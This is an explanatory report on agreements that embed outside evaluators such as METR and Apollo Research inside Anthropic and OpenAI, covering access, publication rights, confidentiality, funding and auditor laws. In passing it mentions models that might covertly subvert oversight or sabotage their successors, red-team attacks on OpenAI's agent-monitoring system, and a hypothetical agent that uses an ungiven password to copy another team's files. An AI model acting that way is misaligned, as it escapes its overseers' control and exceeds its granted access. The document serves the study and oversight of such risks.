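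Companies and evaluators could agree on access before the work starts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), a proposal for evaluators who work inside the companies, recommends this partly so that a developer can't restrict access during a review. A developer might still object that it can't promise 20 days with a model that won't be final until the week before launch. The *Frontier Risk Report* avoided this problem by assessing the companies' internal use of AI over a set period instead of testing a model before its release.

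## Contracts that place outside evaluators inside AI companies

An evaluator who gets a nearly finished model a week or two before its release can't see how the company trained it or what the company's own staff do with it. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms with much the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made the first such agreements with evaluators. The contracts do not appear to be public, so outsiders know the terms only from the parties' announcements and press reports.

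### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in an essay that AI companies embed outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and promised "employee-like access".

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only company staff are using might sabotage its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how it responds when a model does something worrying, and tests of the model reveal little about them.

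Outside evaluators previously had narrower access. In a July 2025 survey response published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during development) and the versions it was considering for launch.

A pledge in an essay or a social media post isn't a contract, so nobody outside OpenAI could make Altman keep his, although researchers and journalists could embarrass him for breaking it. Later in September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This pledge is weaker than Altman's, because a company could arguably keep it without giving the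 auditors anything like an employee's access.

### What the evaluators asked for

Evaluators soon published conditions of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, welcomed the pledges and cited similar posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It asked for at least these five things:

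- Independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
- Several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
- Openness about methods, findings, access and terms. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact reports only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
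- Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when an evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion.
- Access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The Forum's access condition exempts data that belongs to customers and other third parties, but not the company's intellectual property. A company could therefore remove a trade secret from the evaluator's report, but would have to let the evaluator see it first. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully accepted this.

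Reuters reported in the week of 12 October that both companies had initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. In Reuters' follow-up story, carried by CNA, an unnamed person familiar with earlier dealings said the problem is hard to solve because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also bear on how risky its model is, and the two sides then argue about redactions.

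METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it proposed that evaluators should ideally have nearly the same access to code and computing systems, including the training code, as an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

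Anthropic announced its terms the next day. They were almost certainly not a response to METR's proposals or the Reuters report, since negotiating access and publication rights for six people takes longer than a few days. Reuters' source said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Anthropic had also made the first pledge, so it may have wanted much of this anyway.

### Anthropic's three tiers

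Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants outside evaluators to study this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Under its plan, evaluators get one of three levels of access.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Does it need approval to publish? | Redactions | Evaluator |
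|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Material for a narrow investigation | Yes | Anthropic can withhold approval of the report | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No | Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Top | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | No | Much the same as in the middle tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, space in its offices and access to its internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what was removed. For example, METR could write that Anthropic cut two sentences about training, that one cut seemed unnecessary, and that the missing text was METR's best evidence.

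According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR also said its report will describe the scope, access and limitations of its work. The day before, METR had asked developers to accept such disclosure, among other things.

Press reports disagree about what information METR can't see. The first version of Reuters' story, which CNA ran as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. In the later version, customer data, privileged information and architecture are off limits. Reuters may have been correcting itself, or both versions could be true if METR can't look for this information and can't publish any it comes across.

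The difference between redacting details and hiding them from METR matters most for architecture, which affects how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. If Anthropic only redacts architecture details, METR can take them into account and tell readers that it had evidence it can't share. If METR can't see them at all, it may not know that it has missed something. The Forum's conditions would allow Anthropic to redact these details but not to hide them from METR.

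In the lowest tier, Anthropic has the same kind of approval right that it held over METR's reviews earlier in 2026. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio may therefore be hoping for better terms while Anthropic decides whether to approve its criticism. This is informal pressure even if Anthropic never mentions it. It is mildly reassuring that Anthropic put METR in the top tier after METR had published criticism of Anthropic's evidence.

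UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But regulators choose those inspectors and the law gives them access, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself. The press accounts don't say how either side can end the arrangement, or whether METR could explain its departure if Anthropic asked it to leave.

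### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI systems, and Goodfire is a company that develops tools for interpreting models' internals. OpenAI says it gives each assessor some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what the work needs.

| Assessor | What it will assess | Reported access | Publication |
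|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with agreed models, data and staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately OpenAI's monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public findings, subject to redaction |
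| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | Public findings, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Most details of the assessments come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and from OpenAI's announcement, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. METR's part was the least settled. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR and had only preliminarily agreed to the one on monitoring. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed.

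METR agreed to very different terms with Anthropic and OpenAI within about a month. At Anthropic it can examine the company's risks, incidents and practices, while at OpenAI it can examine one training run and perhaps the monitoring. METR asked both companies for broad access, so its own preferences can't explain much of the difference. It may lack the staff for a second large team, but OpenAI's footnote suggests that the company set the limit.

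Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months, or about 500 person-days if all six work full time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had 18 person-days. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI at first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

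Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI will provide code, datasets and results from training runs, and will let Apollo query checkpoints.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might be unfavourable. That promise would be hard to enforce, because Apollo would usually have to see the information to know whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one.

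These terms bind Apollo. On 29 September it wrote that meaningful testing needs access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted much less. If it had refused, it would have lost the chance to study training data that no other company could supply.

The pilot uses the method Apollo Research proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. OpenAI's terms therefore limit Apollo's evidence more than its research design. But an evaluator who tests four claims this way may never look at a problem that none of them covers.

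### Conversations with employees

OpenAI chooses the list of employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

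Apollo can publish what an employee says in these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Some rule of this kind makes sense because an employee may misremember an event or know only part of it. Many newspapers also wouldn't print a serious accusation on one person's word. When the facts are in files that Apollo can open, following the rule takes little more than the time to find them.

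The rule does more harm when the files don't answer the question. To ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and if only a few people are on the approved list, OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. An employee who realises this may keep quiet.

OpenAI's lawyers may also have a reason to refuse attestations that are true. California sued OpenAI the week of the announcement, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A formal statement about another incident could become evidence in that case. This is an inference, and OpenAI has not given it as a reason for the rule.

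### One finding under five sets of terms

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that in May, an AI agent helping to write the company's software used a password nobody had given it and copied files from another team's server. The engineer's manager learned of this the same day but let the agent run for six more days because stopping it would have delayed a launch.

The evaluator then finds an internal log that records the password, the copying and the day the run ended, but has nothing about the manager. The evaluator therefore has both the log and the engineer's word as evidence of the agent's behaviour, but only the engineer's word for what the manager knew.

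The table shows what could happen to this finding under five sets of terms. The terms come from the parties' own accounts and press reports, and the outcomes are inferences from them.

| Terms | Could the evaluator publish it? | In what form | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 terms | Only if the company agreed | Probably none | The company |
| METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol | Only with OpenAI's approval | A passage in the report, or nothing | OpenAI |
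| *Frontier Risk Report* | Only the facts that the company released | Possibly an anonymous account | The company for the facts, METR for the conclusions |
| Anthropic's top tier | Yes | A full account without the redacted details, plus METR's opinion of the redactions | METR, with Anthropic deciding on redactions |
| Apollo's agreement with OpenAI | The agent's behaviour, yes. The manager's knowledge, only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo finds other proof | A conclusion, perhaps without the log, and a note of any refusal to attest | Apollo for the conclusions, OpenAI for redactions and attestations |

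Under the 2023 terms, the evaluator would probably never have met the engineer. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes that early work with AI companies as informal pilots, without formal arrangements or commitments on access. If the team had heard the engineer's story anyway, it could have raised the matter only with the company.

METR's report covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident would have been relevant only if that model was running the agent. The log and what the engineer said are confidential, so OpenAI could have removed the whole finding without breaking its informal understanding with METR that it would not judge conclusions about risk.

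The company's leaders could have read the full account, including the part about the manager, in METR's private report before deciding what METR could disclose in the *Frontier Risk Report*. The public might then have learned only that an agent at one of the four companies had used a password without permission, or nothing if the company had withdrawn.

At Anthropic, METR could apparently publish both parts. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, and no press account mentions an attestation rule. METR might still choose to leave out the manager, because one engineer's account is weak evidence for an accusation, but that would be its own decision.

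Anthropic could remove any customer data in the copied files. If its lawyers had investigated the incident, their notes would be privileged and METR couldn't read them. The engineer could still describe what she saw, because legal privilege generally protects communications with lawyers and not the underlying facts.

Under Apollo's agreement, if the engineer isn't on OpenAI's list, OpenAI will know about the conversation before she can tell her story. If the model and dates fall within the agreed limits, Apollo has a good case for seeing the log, because the agent's behaviour bears on the claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI could then ask Apollo to remove the log entries, and readers would see the conclusion without its evidence.

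Apollo would need an attestation to publish what the manager knew. If OpenAI refused, Apollo might write that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement about when staff learned of the incident. An attentive reader would learn a good deal from that sentence, so OpenAI might argue that it disclosed confidential information. Outsiders don't know whether the contract would allow it.

### Employee-like access in practice

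Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily brought in credible evaluators, but concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI's announcement presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz took this omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise, though he hoped that the pilot would lead to it.

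ITPro reads the same reference to the Accord as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI didn't say that, and the Accord is voluntary. But OpenAI made these agreements after a breach, a public pledge and a White House ceremony, so "nobody was forcing it" is true only in the legal sense.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack. This matters for Apollo's attestation rule because, if the manager in the invented case had written "let it finish" in Slack, an evaluator who could search it would have independent proof and wouldn't need OpenAI to attest to anything.

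Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the agreements by saying that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time and to help establish best practices. OpenAI also said that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Companies and evaluators have indeed not agreed on any, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and METR its proposals one month earlier, so OpenAI had detailed suggestions that it chose not to follow in full.

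Mother Jones argues that an assessment can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. It also objects that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor, and reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The objection to different terms is weaker than the objection to OpenAI approving team members, because a team that studies a training run and a team that reviews test designs need different things. A company has to check the background of anyone it gives access to unreleased models, but it could also use its approval power to reject a known critic, and a nonprofit that expects this may not propose one for its team.

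Anthropic's arrangement with METR answers several of these criticisms, but both companies still choose their own evaluators, which Reuters reported as a concern among experts. METR can publish an unwelcome finding without Anthropic's approval, but nobody outside Anthropic can require the company to invite METR back next year or to invite a tougher evaluator instead. The Forum's conditions included protection from retaliation, such as a promise not to sue, but press accounts of the two companies' terms don't mention any.

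Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked much like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI may make its models safer even if they tell the public little. But under the Forum's conditions, a company that does significant other business with OpenAI would not qualify as an independent evaluator, so Goodfire is probably better described as a supplier of safety research.

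### The dismissed employees

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face breach. After the November announcement he wrote that evaluators needed real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He also called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

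In Boise State Public Radio's story, OpenAI defends the evaluation programme but doesn't discuss the three dismissed employees. The story also doesn't report that the three said they lost their jobs because of their views on evaluators. The order of events is consistent with retaliation, but also with a cause unrelated to evaluators.

The dismissals could affect the evaluators' work regardless of the reason. OpenAI's remaining staff may not know the reason either, and whoever takes over as a contact for outside evaluators will know what happened to Korbak. An approved contact who is worried about her job can answer every question accurately and volunteer nothing. Von Arx said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, but interviews can't do that if employees answer only the questions evaluators already know to ask.

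The Forum's protections against retaliation cover evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. The private interviews that METR proposed in October would give employees some protection, because a company with no one in the room can't easily tell which employee said what. They would offer less protection where OpenAI has approved only a few people to speak.

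## What access requires of the evaluator's own organisation

An evaluator that learns an AI company's secrets has to keep them, which changes how its staff work and talk. METR has described its precautions in unusual detail, in a February 2026 post on confidentiality and, six months later, in an account of two attacks on its systems.

### Code names and silos

METR sorts information into six levels, from public to known only inside one project. The levels apply to its funding, policy work and relationships with AI companies as well as to models. The most restricted facts concern unreleased models, and only the researchers testing a model may know how capable it is, when METR is testing it and which company built it.

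When a company shares an unreleased model, METR generates an animal code name for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the name even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the company the playful-panda lab. Only the researchers testing the model can prompt it or read its answers, and they work on a secret copy of METR's analysis code.

New METR employees practise answering sensitive questions in live mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious slips, such as naming a secret project in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or making public prediction-market forecasts about something they may know about from work.

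Staff should decline to comment on whether METR has access to a model even when it doesn't, because otherwise declining would reveal that it does. Suppose a reporter asks every month whether METR is testing a certain company's next model. If staff truthfully say no for three months and decline to comment in the fourth, the reporter can infer that testing has begun.

### What staff may say about the companies

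METR's staff may not use non-public information when commenting on an AI company. They can point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or repeat METR's finding that one model outperformed another. METR asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability, except in official communications.

Listeners who know that METR tests unreleased models might treat "nobody is close" as a leak, even if the speaker was guessing. But under the rule, if an executive exaggerates the abilities of a forthcoming model, a METR researcher who has tested it must leave the correction to someone who hasn't.

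METR can still say a lot officially. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 on the Hugging Face breach and patterns across the industry. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Careless conversations can also harm a company's employees. CNBC (2026) reported that two of the three dismissed OpenAI employees, Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

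### The SOC 2 report

Companies cannot easily inspect an evaluator's code names and silos, so METR also has a SOC 2 report, a standard document in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on an organisation's controls. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), the firm concluded that METR had designed suitable security controls for its evaluation platform as of 1 August 2025.

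It is a Type 1 report, which assesses the design of controls on a single date. A Type 2 report would also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. The firm examined only the platform METR uses for its evaluations and left out developers' test environments.

The report's intended readers include METR's business partners, prospective partners and regulators. It can't be meant to reassure ordinary customers, because only METR's own staff operate that platform. The main audience was probably AI companies deciding whether to share a model.

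### The stolen key

In March 2026 a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal server that held one of METR's API keys. A flaw in the researcher's app, written largely by AI, silently switched off the login page. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for the key and got it. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of public models.

Nobody noticed for so long partly because the models' developer had given METR the credits, so there was no unexpectedly large invoice to alert it. METR also could not set a spending limit on the key, and was accustomed to odd errors during large tests.

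In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished data, which by mistake included output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never discovered it.

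METR (2026) considers both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead, bought more help from an outside consultancy and planned to hire a full-time security engineer. Before publishing its account of these security failures, it sent a draft to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes after their feedback. METR doesn't say that a contract required this. It may have done this out of ordinary courtesy, but these companies were also the people it most needed to reassure.

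### What a small group would have to add

The hypothetical group of four interpretability researchers spends about $600,000 a year, nearly all of it on salaries. The credits stolen from METR were worth about the same amount, but they gave access only to public models. If someone stole the group's key to an unreleased model, every company whose secrets the group held could stop trusting it.

Protection is a fixed cost, so it takes up a larger share of a small group's resources. METR had about 30 staff at the time of the audit, so a security lead added about 3% to its headcount. The same hire would add 25% to the group of four.

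Silos are even harder to copy. If two of the four test a secret model, the other two can't check their work without joining the silo, and in a shared office they would probably guess what was going on. The group would do better to work on the company's premises and laptops, where the company provides the security, but it would then depend on the company for equipment as well as access.

METR's growth has made these roles easier to fill. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR hired an experienced chief operating officer and more operations and policy staff between March and June. METR thanked its donors for making the hiring possible and did not link these posts to access, so they can't all be attributed to the need for secrecy.

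### Apollo, SecureBio, Transluce and Redwood

The other evaluators have adopted similar rules in some areas. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a conflict-of-interest policy alongside norms on security and publishing. The publishing norm, which Apollo calls differential publishing, sets the audience for each result according to the project's security needs, from a few people inside Apollo to the general public. Apollo's main reasons are that bad actors might exploit findings about dangerous abilities, and that some insights might speed up AI progress without improving safety as much. Neither reason depends on companies having shared secrets with Apollo. Apollo has also advertised for its first legal and compliance manager.

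Under SecureBio's published assessment principles, AI developers may ask it to redact confidential business information but not unfavourable results. SecureBio also keeps some test questions within the organisation, withholds the solutions to other questions, and reports only summary scores so that a company can't train its model on particular tasks.

Transluce hosted the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum, which its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the members would release a shared standard for independent evaluations at the launch.

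Redwood's researchers have worked beside METR's inside OpenAI, first on the Hugging Face breach and then on the test of OpenAI's monitoring. They presumably accepted similar confidentiality duties on those projects, whatever Redwood's own rules are.

The clearest case of a separate team for one company is METR's group at Anthropic. According to the French technology site Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to that group's work. Anthropic says it guards details of its model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Separating the group from the rest of METR might ease that worry, although Anthropic still shares the architecture only after internal approval.

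### Contracts, professional standards and prudence

The evaluators' rules probably have different causes. The secrecy about models comes from the access that companies give. METR labels its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement, and it had no reason to hide which models it was testing because anyone can download them. The code names and secret copies of code are useful only when a company has shared something in confidence.

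Companies can get this result without writing each precaution into a contract. Clubic reports that Anthropic's newer partners start with less access and weaker publication rights while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. An evaluator that wants METR's terms therefore has a strong reason to adopt controls like METR's before anyone asks. This informal coercive pressure may be similar across companies, since the Frontier Model Forum (2025) has published its members' shared practices for secure outside assessments.

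Conflict-of-interest rules come more from the evaluators themselves. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily, which DiMaggio and Powell would call normative isomorphism. But SecureBio's compliance doesn't show that the standard changed anything, because SecureBio helped to write it. An evaluator that joined later and then began publishing disclosures would be better evidence that it did.

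Strong logins, background checks and monitoring are ordinary precautions for any organisation with valuable credentials. METR tightened its defences after the attacks, and would have had reason to do so even if its partners hadn't cared.

### Payment and free tokens

METR accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of AI companies' models, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access and tokens. METR acknowledged in a report that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It said in the same report that it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. If that includes donations, METR has ruled out gifts from wealthy AI company staff, which could help other nonprofits depend less on one foundation.

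Refusing the companies' money is expensive because donors then have to cover the salaries. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has explained that METR competes with the companies for staff because it needs people who understand frontier safety research well enough to judge the companies' arguments.

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the growth if donors will pay the commitments over several years, but METR can afford to turn down fees. A new evaluator without such donors may have to charge the companies it evaluates or leave the work to others.

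The other organisations have settled on different arrangements:

| Evaluator | Payment from AI companies | Stated limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None for risk assessments, but access and free tokens | No other payment from the companies or their employees |
| SecureBio | Covers the cost of some assessments | No payment depends on the results |
| FAR.AI | Market rates where practical | At most 10% of its yearly revenue |
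| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Anthropic pays Accenture directly | Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long term |

FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for-profit developers market rates to avoid subsidising them. This is a reasonable objection to METR's policy of testing models for free, because METR's donors then pay for work that benefits a company with billions of dollars in revenue. FAR.AI's cap means it could lose every AI company as a client and still keep at least nine-tenths of its income. It has also turned down contracts that would have restricted its right to publish.

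Apollo argues that companies should pay evaluators fairly. It also sells tools for monitoring AI agents, so an AI company could be both a customer and a subject of its research. About 20% of Transluce's funding has come from earned revenue, which it hopes to grow into a sustainable business. Transluce also asks for donations, partly so that it can put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflict with it. Epoch AI publishes a list of clients that includes xAI, Anthropic and METR, a simple safeguard that the secrecy clause in its FrontierMath contract delayed.

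METR could pay for its own tokens on public models, which would remove one favour and, judging by the theft, give it a reason to check its bill. But unreleased models have no market price, so METR could spend all $71 million and still have no right to test one.

### Anthropic's test of independence

Anthropic has set out four requirements for its evaluators, according to Clubic. They need expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence, meaning they hold no equity in Anthropic and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

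METR meets the financial part of this test, but whether it meets the operational part depends on what "operational" covers. Its embedded team relies on Anthropic's offices and laptops, and Anthropic can decline to continue the arrangement. METR could survive that because its money comes from elsewhere, but it would lose the evidence it needs for one of its main projects. An evaluator that takes no fees can still be dependent by the standard of Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who told CNBC that an auditor's independence also depends on whether it would lose future work after an unfavourable report.

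Accenture is in nearly the opposite position. Anthropic pays it directly, so on a plain reading it fails the financial requirement, but it is such a large consulting firm that losing the evaluation fee would hardly affect it. Its more serious conflict is that, according to NPR, another part of its business with Anthropic is promoting the use of the company's AI tools, the same product its colleagues are testing. That work could be worth far more than the fee.

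Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said it was paying Accenture because the work was urgent. It was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own money, which came from philanthropists.

Personal connections are harder to write into criteria. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence from Anthropic, pointing to the company's links with the AI safety movement, from which METR also came. Under its recent conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs "required skills and potential bias".

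Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. Anthropic's requirement of deep expertise therefore conflicts with a strict version of its independence requirement. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) identifies two risks. Assessors who used to work at an AI company may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope for a job at a company they are evaluating. Disclosure would be enough for friendships, but people who hold shares in a company should not work on its evaluation.

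### Auditor laws and bargaining power

Evaluators currently have little power to insist on better terms. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before its release, but SecureBio received four. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed what had happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

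In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers SB 813's progress through the legislature. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the idea, wants the government to license these organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A federal bill introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, contains a similar provision, and Fathom helped to draft it.

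At present an evaluator mainly has to convince the company that it can keep secrets. Under a licensing scheme, it would also have to convince the state that it was competent and independent, and it could lose its licence for going easy on a client. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on AI companies for revenue might start approving whatever keeps those companies happy. Fathom has an interest in this argument, but the incentive he describes is real.

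A legal duty to undergo audits would help evaluators because a company could no longer turn them all away, as it can under a registry or licensing scheme alone. How much it helps depends on who chooses the evaluator. Suppose a law requires an audit before each release and a state has licensed five auditors. One insists on 20 business days, and the other four accept ten. A company in a hurry hires one of the four, and the strictest auditor is no better off. If the law itself required 20 business days, the company could not avoid that requirement by choosing a different auditor.

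Koivula and Tlaie cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees. American law already required listed companies such as Enron to have their accounts audited. This guaranteed Andersen a market for its services, but Andersen still depended on Enron, which chose and paid its own auditor.

Requiring companies to undergo audits would therefore help evaluators most if the law also set minimum access and time, and if someone other than the company chose or paid the auditor. Access matters as much as money here because it shapes an evaluator's whole method, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out. A pooled fund, which Koivula and Tlaie propose and Anthropic favours in the long term, would address payment but leave companies in control of access.

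Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California bills, and OpenAI says it would prefer a federal requirement. They may support the bills because they want credible evaluators, expect mild terms, or would rather follow one national rule than several state ones.

Evaluators would probably have the most bargaining power in the first years of such a duty, while few organisations can do the work. Freedman estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Big accounting and consulting firms, which already have compliance departments, insurance and security teams, could later enter the market. If states require these for a licence, METR could meet the requirement with some extra hiring, but the four hypothetical researchers would have to find a larger organisation to work under.
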